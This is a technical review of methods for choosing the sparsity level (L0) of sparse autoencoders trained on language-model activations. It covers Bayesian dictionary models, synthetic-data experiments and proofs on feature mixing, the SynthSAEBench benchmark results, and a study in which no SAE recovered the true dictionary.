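BIC also needs a sample size, and it isn't clear which to use. With a billion tokens, the penalty per value is $\ln(10^9) = 20.7$ in units of $\sigma^2$. But only the 768 entries of a token's activation bear directly on that token's values, and using 768 as the sample size gives a penalty of $\ln 768 = 6.6$. Ramírez and Sapiro note that the original form of MDL is equivalent to BIC for large samples, but that equivalence assumes a fixed number of parameters, whereas here each new token adds its own. Bai and Ng's criterion allows the number of factor scores to grow with the sample, but it penalizes each factor in the model, however rarely it is active.

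### Bayesian models with unlimited dictionaries

Some Bayesian models treat the dictionary size and the number of active features as unknowns and infer both. Many use the Indian buffet process, which *A New Class of Time Dependent Latent Factor Models with Applications* (2019) traces to a 2005 paper by Griffiths and Ghahramani. The process treats inputs as customers at a buffet and features as dishes. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean $\alpha$. If $m$ earlier customers took a dish, customer $n$ takes it with probability $m/n$. Customer $n$ then takes a random number of new dishes, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean $\alpha/n$.

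Every customer takes $\alpha$ dishes on average, so $\alpha$ is the true L0. The expected number of different dishes taken by $n$ customers is $\alpha(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n)$, which grows without limit, roughly as $\alpha\ln n$. In this model, L0 has a definite value even though the number of features doesn't. This weakens the argument that L0 must be arbitrary because nobody can say how many features a network has.

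Closely related models use the beta process. *Bayesian Nonparametric Dictionary Learning for Compressed Sensing MRI* (2013) uses one to learn a dictionary for patches of medical images, and reports that earlier work with the method successfully inferred the dictionary size and the number of elements per patch. The model starts with more elements than it needs, and inference drives the probability of using the surplus ones towards zero.

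The estimated number of active latents depends partly on the prior. In *Discriminative Bayesian Dictionary Learning for Classification* (2015), the prior number of active elements is Poisson with mean $a/b$, where $a$ and $b$ are parameters of the prior. Plenty of data can move the estimate away from that mean, but the Poisson shape fits language poorly. A Poisson count with mean 32 almost always lies between 15 and 50, while the number of active latents per token varies much more widely in Bussmann and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE. The basic process also ties the dictionary size to L0. With 65 active features per token and a billion tokens, it predicts about 1,400 features in total, far fewer than the 25,000 latents of the GPT-2 SAE. The medical-imaging model has an extra parameter that can raise this number.

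In *The convergent Indian buffet process*, Ohn (2022) modified the process so that the expected number of features approaches a limit as data accumulate. *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering* (2026) points out that the beta process cannot identify two nearly parallel directions as redundant. If both were active whenever one feature was present, they would inflate L0 as well as the dictionary size. *Nonparametric Bayesian sparse factor models with application to gene expression modeling* (2010) uses the Indian buffet process to determine which genes each factor affects, so its model infers the number of factors but not how many are active in a sample.

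Ramírez and Sapiro criticize the Bayesian approach for offering no objective way to compare models with different priors and for requiring heavy computation. A standard sampler updates the on/off variable for each latent on each token in turn, so decomposing a language model's activations on a billion tokens with 25,000 latents would take 25 trillion updates per pass.

### Adaptive autoencoders and effective counts

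Variational autoencoders (VAEs) approximate Bayesian inference with less computation. A VAE's encoder outputs a mean and a noise level for each latent dimension, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a second term that measures how far each distribution is from a standard normal one. This second term resembles a description length. A dimension whose distribution is standard normal adds nothing to it, while one with a typical mean and a noise level of 0.01 adds about $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits.

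*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu et al., 2025) explains why an ordinary VAE can't estimate L0. An unneeded dimension fills with noise, which the decoder has to block by setting the corresponding weights to zero. Those weights are the same for every input, so the dimension becomes useless for all inputs. The VAE ends up with one fixed set of active dimensions, like the factors in factor analysis.

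The VAEase model multiplies each latent by one minus its noise level before decoding. On an unneeded dimension, the noise level is near 1, so the decoder receives approximately zero. On an active dimension, it is near 0, and the value passes through almost unchanged. The set of active dimensions can therefore differ between inputs. VAEase also learns the variance of the reconstruction error during training, so the user doesn't have to choose a sparsity penalty.

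Lu and colleagues prove that, for data lying on several low-dimensional surfaces, the best solution recovers the surfaces' structure. In their experiments, VAEase estimated dimensions more accurately than SAEs and ordinary VAEs, and it represented language model activations with fewer active latents and no more error. A surface's dimension equals the number of active features only if each feature varies freely in strength and adds its own direction. A feature that is always on at one fixed strength adds no dimension. The learned variance doesn't resolve the noise question either, since in their theory it shrinks towards zero at the optimum. The objective also doesn't appear to count the bits needed to tell the decoder which dimensions are active, which made up two thirds of the 1,405 bits in the GPT-2 calculation.

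Bereska and colleagues also use entropy to compute a count directly, which they call the effective number of features. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 latents were active at some point, but the effective number was 5,600. If we apply their formula to a single input, latents with strengths 10, 1 and 1 count as 1.8 active latents instead of 3. This method avoids a sharp cutoff between weak and absent features, but the result is no longer the number of features present.

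Bereska and colleagues tested their count on toy networks that represented 20 features with five neurons. The values they obtained through an SAE correlated at 0.94 with those computed from the networks' weights. On another synthetic task, they increased the SAE's dictionary size from 0.5 to 16 times the number of neurons. The count levelled off with a suitable L1 penalty, but with a weak one it kept rising as the SAE split features into finer pieces.

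## Small synthetic experiments where the true number is known

With synthetic data, we can train SAEs at several values of L0 and compare each dictionary with the directions that generated the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first published experiments of this kind in August 2025, and ICML accepted the paper for 2026. These experiments are the main basis for their view that a wrong L0 gives wrong features. They also found that reconstruction error, the usual measure of an SAE's quality, can be lower for an SAE with wrong features than for one with correct features.

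The synthetic data follow the dictionary model exactly. In most experiments, the features have perpendicular directions. Each feature is either absent or present with a slightly varying strength, and a correlation matrix controls which features tend to occur together. Unless noted otherwise, the SAEs have exactly as many latents as there are features, so a shortage of latents can't explain their mistakes. Most are BatchTopK SAEs, which allow a fractional average L0.

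### Five features

The smallest model has five features in 20 dimensions. Each feature is present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

An SAE trained at an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. At 1.8, the latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up a positive component of feature 0, but no components of one another. When the correlations were −0.4 instead, the component of feature 0 was negative. The runs at 1.8 started from the correct dictionary, and training moved the SAE away from it.

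Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the negative components especially harmful because most pairs of topics in language rarely occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature, and the negative of a feature's direction may not necessarily represent anything in the model.

They then varied the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5 while keeping L0 at 1.8. Stronger correlations caused more mixing, with the same sign as the correlation, and zero correlation caused none. Lowering L0 from 2.0 to 1.7 at a fixed correlation also caused more mixing. Below 1.7, the latents no longer resembled the features enough to measure the mixing. When the feature directions overlapped slightly, as they do in superposition, an L0 of 1.8 damaged the SAE too much, but the same pattern appeared at 1.9. An SAE may therefore tolerate a smaller error in L0 when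 there is superposition.

### Fifty features

The larger model is the one with 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. The most common feature has a probability of 0.345, the rarest has 0.05, and the correlations are random. (These probabilities add up to 9.9, not 11, so the features may be more common in the generated data than the description implies. The difference hardly matters when comparing SAEs trained at 5, 11 and 18, but it makes the exact location of the true L0 less certain.)

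At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered all 50 features. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for common features were the worst. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed features.

An invented example shows why an L0 that is too high allows wrong answers. Take two perpendicular features $f_1$ and $f_2$, and give the SAE the directions

$$l_1 = f_1 - 0.2f_2, \qquad l_2 = f_2 - 0.2f_1.$$

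Then $l_1 + 0.2\,l_2 = 0.96f_1$, so the SAE can rebuild $f_1$ exactly by using both latents with positive weights, and by symmetry it can rebuild $f_2$. (The directions here are not scaled to length 1, which makes no difference.) This dictionary has zero error, like the correct one, but it needs two active latents on inputs that contain only one feature. The SAE cannot activate the extra latents at the true L0, but it can at a higher L0, where reconstruction error no longer favors the correct dictionary.

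Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained JumpReLU SAEs, whose L0 depends on a penalty weight $\lambda$. L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of $\lambda$. These SAEs had no target L0, so this is independent evidence that a particular L0 suits the data. A likely reason is that the synthetic features are either absent or have strengths near 1. Leaving out a feature of strength 1 raises the squared error by about 1, while keeping its latent active adds a penalty of at most $\lambda$, so the SAE should keep every feature for any $\lambda$ well below 1. If many features were only weakly present, L0 would probably change gradually with $\lambda$, with no clear plateau.

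### Reconstruction error favours the wrong dictionary

Researchers who introduce a new kind of SAE usually plot reconstruction quality against L0 and prefer the SAE with the higher curve. To test this practice, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE by hand from the 50 correct directions and limited it to the same L0 as the trained SAEs.

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. The correct dictionary does worse because it leaves out five or six features on an average input, each adding an error of nearly 1, while the trained SAE's mixed latents each recover parts of several features. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct dictionary, although their latents bore little resemblance to any feature.

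A training method that always found the correct features would rank below existing methods on a sparsity–reconstruction plot at every L0 lower than the true L0. These plots can still be informative at or above the true L0, but a researcher who doesn't know the true L0 can't tell which part of the plot to trust.

The comparison puts the correct dictionary at a slight disadvantage, because the hand-built SAE has no bias terms. A decoder bias could supply the average amount of each feature that the SAE leaves out. By a rough calculation, this would lower the error from 4.88 to a little over 4, which is still far above 2.73, so most of the trained SAE's advantage comes from mixing.

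### A proof with two features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that mixing can lower the error in a case small enough to work out by hand. Two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, have strength 1 whenever they are present. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. It is a tied SAE, which means that its encoder and decoder use the same directions, and it has no biases. Its second latent points along $f_2$, and its first is a mixture scaled to length 1:

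$$l_1 = \frac{\alpha f_1 + (1-\alpha) f_2}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2}}.$$

The correct dictionary has $\alpha = 1$. If only $f_1$ is present, the squared error is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2},$$

and if both are present and the SAE uses $l_1$, it is

$$\frac{(1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2}.$$

In their numerical example, $f_1$ occurs alone with probability 0.4 and together with $f_2$ with probability 0.4:

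| Features present | Probability | Error with separate latents ($\alpha = 1$) | Error with a mixture ($\alpha = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ only | 0.4 | 0 | 0.308 |
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 0.4 | 1 | 0.077 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected error** | | **0.4** | **0.154** |

The mixture is slightly wrong on inputs with $f_1$ alone but much closer on inputs with both features. The best possible $\alpha$ lowers the expected error only a little further, to 0.153.

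A weakness of this example is that $f_2$ never occurs alone. Apart from zero, the data contain only two points, $f_1$ and $f_1+f_2$. An SAE with one latent for each point would have no reconstruction error and use 0.8 active latents on average, instead of the true 1.2. Nothing in these activations shows that $f_2$ is a separate feature, so it isn't clear that the mixed dictionary is wrong.

This is easy to repair. Let $f_2$ also occur alone with probability 0.1, which leaves 0.1 for inputs with neither feature. The second latent reconstructs $f_2$ perfectly, so the expected errors are still 0.4 and 0.154. (Mixing $f_1$ into the second latent instead lowers the error even more, to 0.047.)

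In the repaired example, however, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are uncorrelated. Feature $f_1$ has a total probability of 0.8, $f_2$ has 0.5, and both occur together with probability $0.4 = 0.8 \times 0.5$. The proof therefore predicts mixing for uncorrelated features, where the five-feature experiment found none.

### The general theorem

A second theorem covers any number of perpendicular features. It again assumes a tied SAE without biases, here a TopK SAE with at most $K$ active latents and as many latents in total as features. If the SAE sometimes uses latent $i$ but leaves out latent $j$ when feature $j$ is present, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected squared error, so some small change to it lowers the error.

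To prove this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add a small amount $\varepsilon$ of feature $j$ to latent $i$:

$$l_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{f_i + \varepsilon f_j}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}.$$

Let the two features have strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$. When the SAE leaves out latent $j$, the error from these features is

$$\frac{(m_i\varepsilon - m_j)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$, its slope is $-2m_im_j$, which is negative. On all other inputs the error either stays the same or grows only with $\varepsilon^2$, so for small $\varepsilon$ the reduction is larger. If $A$ stands for the inputs on which the SAE uses latent $i$ and wrongly leaves out latent $j$, the slope of the total error is

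$$-2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_im_j \mid A] < 0.$$

The argument is sound, but the condition holds whenever some inputs contain more than $K$ features, even if the average is $K$ or lower. If the five features in the small model were independent, 32% of inputs would contain at least three. According to the theorem, a TopK SAE with $K = 2$ would then move away from the correct dictionary, even though 2 is the true L0.

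The two-feature proof has the same property. The true L0 can be below 1 even when the features co-occur, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that it always exceeds 1 in that case. If $f_1$ occurs alone with probability 0.1 and with $f_2$ with probability 0.1, the average number of active features is 0.3. A limit of one latent per input is well above that, yet mixing still lowers the expected error from 0.1 to 0.038.

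BatchTopK avoids this difficulty because it can use five latents on one input and none on another. With an average of 2 latents per input, it does not have to leave out any feature in the five-feature model, which fits the experimental result. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK SAEs but expect them to behave like BatchTopK. Their theorem gives a reason to doubt this, at least when the number of active features varies a lot between inputs.

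### Why uncorrelated features did not mix

The theorem only requires features to occur together; they don't have to be correlated. It also predicts that the added component is always positive, because the strengths are positive. In a remark after the proof, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the sign reverses for anti-correlated features, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. The experiments found no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing at negative correlations, so something must differ between the theorem and the experiments.

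The bias terms are a likely explanation. The paper defines its SAEs with biases, while both proofs leave them out. Suppose an SAE has the correct directions and a decoder bias with a component $b_j$ along $f_j$. On inputs where latent $j$ is off, the error along $f_j$ is $r_j = m_j - b_j$. Adding a small amount $\varepsilon$ of $f_j$ to latent $i$ then changes the expected squared error by approximately

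$$-2\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[a_i r_j],$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of latent $i$ and $r_j$ counts as zero when latent $j$ is on.

Without a bias, as in the theorem, $r_j$ is never negative, so the average product is positive whenever the features occur together. With a bias, training can set $b_j$ to the average strength of feature $j$ on inputs where latent $j$ is off. The average of $r_j$ is then zero, and $\mathbb{E}[a_ir_j]$ measures only whether latent $i$ tends to be active when the SAE misses feature $j$. This expectation is zero for uncorrelated features.

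We can estimate the size of the effect in the five-feature model. Give every feature a strength of 1, and suppose that at an L0 of 1.8 the SAE misses one in ten of the features present, at random. Each latent is then off on 64% of inputs, including the 4% on which it should be on, so $b_j = 0.04/0.64 = 1/16$. The average product $\mathbb{E}[a_ir_j]$ comes out as follows:

| Correlation between features $i$ and $j$ | Without a bias | With a bias |
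|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.006 | −0.0135 |
| 0 | 0.014 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.023 | 0.0135 |

Only the column with a bias has the same signs as the experiments. Without a bias, the predicted cosine similarity between a latent and an uncorrelated feature is only about 0.03, so uncorrelated features may have mixed too faintly to notice. But faint mixing can't explain why the mixing was negative for anti-correlated features.

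The calculation also relies on BatchTopK. In a large batch, BatchTopK works much like a single threshold, so whether one latent is on hardly depends on the others. In a TopK SAE, feature $j$ is left out of an input only when $K$ other latents are on, which makes latent $i$ more likely to be among them. Uncorrelated features could therefore mix in a TopK SAE even with a bias. Training a BatchTopK SAE without biases would test the explanation. If the explanation is right, the SAE should mix uncorrelated features slightly and never add a negative component.

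Earlier experiments support the role of the bias. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with a single latent on data with two features, which were active with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.2. When the features were independent, the latent learned only the more common one. The decoder bias learned the other with a strength of 0.2, its average in the data.

The mixing that occurs with dependent features is called "feature hedging." When the second feature could occur only with the first, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. When the features were anti-correlated, the latent contained a negative amount of the second.

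When the features had a weak positive correlation, the latent mixed them at an L1 penalty weight of 0.001 but learned the first one correctly at 0.1. A positive component of the second feature makes the latent respond to inputs that contain only that feature, so the penalty discourages it. A negative component doesn't make the latent active more often, and a stronger penalty did not remove it. BatchTopK SAEs have no L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues also found that an SAE with two latents recovered both features whether they were positively or negatively correlated, even with the weak penalty.

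In older work on dictionary learning, starting with too low an L0 did no lasting harm. Schnass (2018), in *Dictionary learning*, studied an algorithm that alternates between choosing the active directions for each input and updating the directions. The active features in the data were chosen at random, and their coefficients had random signs. A version that started with few active directions and slowly raised the number recovered the correct dictionary on synthetic data.

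The formula above suggests that this is because random signs make positive and negative products cancel, so $\mathbb{E}[a_ir_j]$ is zero even without a bias. By this argument, a low L0 pulls a correct dictionary towards mixtures only when the missing features are predictable from the remaining latents. Such predictability is probably normal in language, where topics, grammar and wording depend on one another.

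Random signs don't prevent the opposite error of allowing too many active directions. When features are perpendicular, even one extra active direction lets wrong dictionaries fit as well as the correct one. For example, if we replace $f_2$ with $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$ and allow negative coefficients, we can still rebuild any input exactly with at most one extra direction.

### The decoder similarity score

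With real activations, we can't compare the dictionary with the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose a score that needs only the dictionary. The decoder similarity score is the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of its $h$ directions $d_i$:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}}\sum_{i<j}|\cos(d_i,d_j)|.$$

If the features are perpendicular and the SAE has learned them correctly, the score is 0. Suppose instead that the latents contain amounts $\gamma_i$ of a shared feature $g$:

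$$d_i = \sqrt{1-\gamma_i^2}\,f_i + \gamma_i g.$$

The cosine similarity between latents $i$ and $j$ is then $\gamma_i\gamma_j$, so the score rises as soon as two latents contain some of $g$. The absolute value prevents positive and negative similarities from cancelling.

In the five-feature model, for example, suppose four latents each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with feature 0, and the fifth points exactly along it. Four of the ten pairs of latents have a similarity of 0.3 and the other six have 0.09, so the score is 0.174. The score would be the same if the four latents each had a similarity of -0.3 with feature 0.

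The proof shows that one kind of mixing raises the score, but a low score doesn't guarantee a correct dictionary. For example, the directions $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(f_1-f_2)/\sqrt2$ both mix two features equally, but they are perpendicular, so they add nothing to the score. The case for using the score is therefore mostly empirical.

In the 50-feature model, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It rose sharply below 11 but was fairly flat just above it, so the score is better for detecting when L0 is too low than when L0 is slightly too high. With JumpReLU SAEs, the minimum was also near the true value.

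The first version of the paper relied mainly on a different score, which used both the dictionary and the activations. This score projects each input onto every latent's direction and takes one of the middle-ranked projections. If the dictionary is correct, that projection should be close to zero, because most latents represent features that are absent. If the latents are mixtures of features, more of them overlap with the features that are present. Across SAEs with an L0 from 2 to 25, trained with five random seeds each, this score was also lowest at 11, whether the rank was 12 or 18. Both measures would still fail if a wrong dictionary happened to have small overlaps.

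Superposition makes the score harder to interpret. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, so the true directions overlap. The score was still lowest at roughly the true L0. But random directions in 40 dimensions have an average absolute similarity of about 0.126. If every latent also contained 0.3 of a shared feature, that would add about 0.09 to each similarity before taking the absolute value. Since about half of the original overlaps are negative, the average would rise only to about 0.146. The same amount of mixing changes the score by 0.02 instead of the 0.09 it would add if the features were orthogonal. The correct dictionary also no longer has the lowest possible score, because other sets of 50 directions may overlap less.

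Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried using the score to adjust L0 during training. Every 100 steps, their procedure estimates whether the last change in L0 raised or lowered the score, then changes L0 again. L0 has to start above the true value and come down slowly, because an SAE whose L0 falls too low, even temporarily, can get permanently stuck with bad latents. A small downward push keeps L0 moving through the region above the true value where the score is flat. This worked very well on the synthetic data, but it needed a lot of tuning on language models, where the score's minimum is often less clear.

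Schnass's algorithm instead starts from a low value and works upwards. It also removes redundant directions and adds promising ones, so the user doesn't have to supply the number of features either. The opposite strategies make sense because a low starting value worked on data with random signs but can do lasting damage when features are correlated and positive.

### The target depends on dictionary size

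The experiments so far gave the SAE one latent per feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data, with an L0 between 1 and 20. They reasoned that these SAEs should represent the 25 most common features, because those contribute most to the error. On average, 7.6 of those features are active per input, so the target L0 is 7.6 instead of 11.

The decoder similarity score was lowest near an L0 of 7.6, where the latents also mixed features least. Even there, the latents contained parts of the 25 features that had no latent of their own, so choosing the best L0 did not make up for a dictionary that was too small.

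The true L0 of 11 is a property of the data, but the L0 that gave the cleanest latents also depended on the dictionary size, so the correct L0 for an SAE can differ from the true L0 of the data. To calculate the target of 7.6, the experimenters had to know which features a small SAE should learn. Ranking features by frequency works here because they have similar strengths. If strengths varied widely, a rare but strong feature could affect the error more than a common but weak one, and the target would change.

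Researchers working with language models have no such ranking, and their dictionaries are probably too small. Chanin and colleagues looked for evidence of this in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They trained SAEs, then continued training two copies of each, one with 64 added latents and one without. If the old latents contain parts of features that now get their own latents, they should lose those parts. The researchers therefore measured how far the old latents shifted along the new directions, and subtracted the shift along random directions.

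Such shifts occurred at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536 latents, and were much larger in small dictionaries. In one case, a new latent responded to references to CSS files in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link such files.

For BatchTopK SAEs, a very low L0 also seemed to increase the shifts, but much less than a small dictionary did. The test detects only the parts of features that move into new latents, so this result doesn't show that L0 matters less for mixing in general. If two features already have their own latents and a low L0 mixes them, adding 64 latents for other features may not reveal the mixing.

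## Larger and harder synthetic tests

SAEs trained at the true L0 recovered every feature in the small models, but those models had few features, which were mostly perpendicular, and the SAEs usually had a latent for each one. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested SAEs without these advantages.

### SynthSAEBench

Their benchmark, also used as the large example for the uniqueness theorems, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The feature directions are nearly random, and a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. The most common feature is active on 40% of inputs and the rarest on 0.05%, with frequencies falling off roughly as word frequencies do.

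About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, which imitate hierarchies such as animal, dog and golden retriever. Each tree has a root and three lower levels, and every feature above the lowest level has four children. A child can be active only when its parent is, and each parent has at most one active child at a time. A child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. The true L0 of the whole model is 34.

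Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each value. They used only 4,096 latents because they think a language model has more features than any SAE has latents. Two of these kinds have not yet been described. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct each input four times, using its first 128 latents, its first 512, its first 2,048 and all 4,096. This pushes general features into the early latents. A matching-pursuit SAE has no separate encoder and picks its latents one at a time.

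Two scores compare the SAEs with the truth. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different feature and averages the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for the feature that its direction matches best. Precision is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active, and F1 is their harmonic mean, averaged over all latents. The benchmark's documentation, Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, gives the scores at two values of L0:

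| SAE | F1, L0 = 20 | F1, L0 = 25 | MCC, L0 = 20 | MCC, L0 = 25 | Variance explained, L0 = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 78% |
| BatchTopK | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 79% |
| JumpReLU | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 80% |
| L1 penalty | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 77% |
| Matching pursuit | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 84% |

No SAE fully recovered the features at any L0. The best F1 was about 0.88, while logistic-regression classifiers trained on labelled activations reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contain information that the SAEs miss. Setting L0 correctly doesn't guarantee success on other synthetic data either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), most kinds of SAE recovered almost nothing at the true L0 of 20.

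Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision, partly because L0 limits both. Suppose an SAE represents a set of features of which 25 are active on an average input. At an L0 of 15, it can detect at most 60% of their occurrences. At an L0 of 45, an average of at least 20 active latents per input match no active feature, so at most 56% of the SAE's activations can be correct.

### Why 25 and not 34

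Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran several of their experiments at an L0 of 25, which they call a good setting for most of the SAEs, although the true L0 is 34. The two numbers differ because the SAEs have fewer latents than there are features. According to Decode Research, the 4,096 most common features have a true L0 of about 25, and the other 12,288 add the remaining nine. The same effect appeared in the small models with a narrow SAE.

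However, when Chanin (2026) trained the same five kinds of SAE on the benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, only the Matryoshka SAEs had their best F1 at an L0 of 25 to 30. For the other four, F1 fell steadily as L0 rose from 15 to 45. But MCC rose or levelled off as L0 increased, so the two scores are highest at different values of L0 for the same SAEs.

Decode Research attributes the better results at 20 to feature absorption, in which a latent for a specific feature takes over the direction of its parent, and the parent's own latent stays off. Dorrell's analysis predicted this arrangement for dogs and labradors.

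Absorption could greatly reduce the number of active latents an SAE needs on this benchmark. The 4,096 most common features all belong to trees, and because a child's strength follows its parent's, one latent can approximate both well. Based on the published frequencies, about eight roots are active on an average input. The 25 active features therefore form about eight chains, so an SAE that absorbed every parent would need only about eight active latents.

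Averaging F1 over latents also favours a low L0. The 128 roots are 3% of the 4,096 features but account for about a third of the activity. An SAE that ignored every root and detected everything else perfectly would have an L0 of about 17 and an F1 of about 0.97. The peak in F1 is therefore weak evidence about the correct L0, even when the true features are known.

### How much of the failure is due to width

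Later work raised the F1 score considerably without a wider dictionary. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a March 2026 blog post by one of the benchmark's developers, describes having Anthropic's AI, Claude, work on the problem. The resulting SAE reached an F1 of 0.97 and an MCC of 0.84 with 4,096 latents. A commenter reported an F1 of 0.989 from a similar project. The gains came from changes to the encoder and to training, including an added encoder step that corrects the first estimate of the active latents and a training schedule that starts with a high L0 and lowers it.

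SAEs with too few latents can therefore reach a higher F1 than the earlier ones did. The improvements may not all generalize, though. Claude tried many ideas against a single synthetic model, and the developer suspects that some of the gains are specific to that model.

MCC has a lower ceiling. The developer trained a decoder with 4,096 directions on the features' true activations, which amounts to giving the SAE a perfect encoder, and still got an MCC of only about 0.87. An invented example shows why. Suppose a feature $f$ has a latent but its four children $g_1,\dots,g_4$ do not. Whenever $f$ is active, exactly one child is active too, each equally often and as strongly as $f$. If the directions are perpendicular, the decoder direction with the smallest squared error is

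$$f + \tfrac14(g_1+g_2+g_3+g_4),$$

which has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{1+4/16} \approx 0.89$ with $f$. The latent can be active on exactly the right inputs and still have the wrong direction. No choice of L0 removes this error, because it comes from missing latents and a training objective that rewards reconstruction.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend the narrow dictionary, arguing that SAEs for language models have the same shortage of latents, so a good method should find clean features despite it. This is a reasonable aim for new methods, but the narrow dictionary makes the benchmark less useful for isolating the effect of L0.

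### Matching pursuit and overlapping features

A standard SAE's encoder decides on all latents in one pass, so overlap between features can mislead it. A more careful search might be expected to find better features. Matching-pursuit SAEs test this idea. They start with the whole activation and repeat three steps $k$ times:

1. Find the latent whose direction has the largest inner product with what remains.
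2. Add that latent to the reconstruction.
3. Subtract its contribution and continue with the rest.

The matching-pursuit SAEs explained the most variance of the five kinds but had the lowest F1. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536 while keeping L0 at 25. With fewer dimensions, the same features overlap more. As the overlap increased, the matching-pursuit SAEs explained more variance even though their F1 and MCC fell, while the other SAEs explained less.

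The overlap gives the search more ways to reduce the error. After a few steps, the remainder is a mixture of many features. By a rough calculation, the best of 4,096 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with a random remainder in 768 dimensions, and 0.23 in 256 dimensions. Adding that direction removes 1.7% of the squared error in the larger space and 5% in the smaller one. The search can therefore reduce the error at every step by adding a latent that doesn't correspond to any feature present.

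The encoder that Claude designed had a similar weakness. One correction step improved F1. Using more than three steps, or more learned parameters, raised the variance explained but made the latents track the true features less well. Better search can help an SAE, but researchers can't use the improvement in reconstruction to tell whether it did.

### An experiment in which no SAE found the dictionary

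Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, studied a smaller but more crowded model, with 256 features in 64 dimensions. Each feature is active on one input in 32, so about eight are active at a time. In some versions, Plascencia nested pairs of features, so that one could be active only when the other was. The dependent features are then active less often, and when every pair is nested, only about four features are active on average.

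The protocol came from a published open problem about when SAEs recover nested features and when they merge them. Plascencia trained plain L1 SAEs from 20 random starting points in each of ten settings, 200 fits in total. To count as recovered, every feature needed its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

None of the 200 SAEs recovered the dictionary, and none contained a latent that met the definition of two merged features. Only 0.42% of the features had a matching latent. Reconstruction was still nearly perfect, with an error of about a thousandth of the activation's squared length in the worst setting. The share of latents that were active was 9.9 to 27.9 times the true share of active features. Plascencia calls this combination a diffuse phase.

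Multiplying these shares by the dictionary size gives the number of active latents. Seven of the ten settings were:

| Latents | Nested pairs | Penalty $\lambda$ | Features active | Latents active | Median best cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | None | 0.01 | 8.0 | 123 | 0.58 |
| 256 | Half | 0.0001 | 6.1 | 80 | 0.47 |
| 256 | Half | 0.001 | 6.1 | 78 | 0.57 |
| 256 | Half | 0.003 | 6.1 | 115 | 0.73 |
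| 256 | Half | 0.01 | 6.1 | 122 | 0.58 |
| 256 | All | 0.01 | 4.1 | 115 | 0.47 |
| 512 | Half | 0.001 | 6.1 | 120 | 0.71 |

The figure of 9.9 comes from the SAEs with 512 latents. Their dictionaries are twice as large as the true one, so they had about 20 times as many active latents as there were active features.

In all ten settings, at least 75 latents were active in a space of 64 dimensions, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the dictionary matches the true features. For example, a dictionary could contain 128 directions that form a tight frame in this space, plus the negative of each. For almost any activation, exactly half of these 256 directions have a positive inner product with it. Adding those 128 directions, each weighted by half its inner product, rebuilds the activation exactly. This works for pure noise as well as for the synthetic data, so it requires no knowledge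 of the features. It also activates 50% of the latents, close to the 45% to 48% that Plascencia found at the two strongest penalties.

The trained SAEs had learned something about the features, since 256 random directions would have a median best cosine similarity of only about 0.34, but they fell well short of recovering the dictionary. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing. Plascencia then trained 3,300 more SAEs with a faster, more common optimizer across all 165 settings of the open problem. None of these recovered the dictionary either, though a third of them had only 128 latents and could not have done so.

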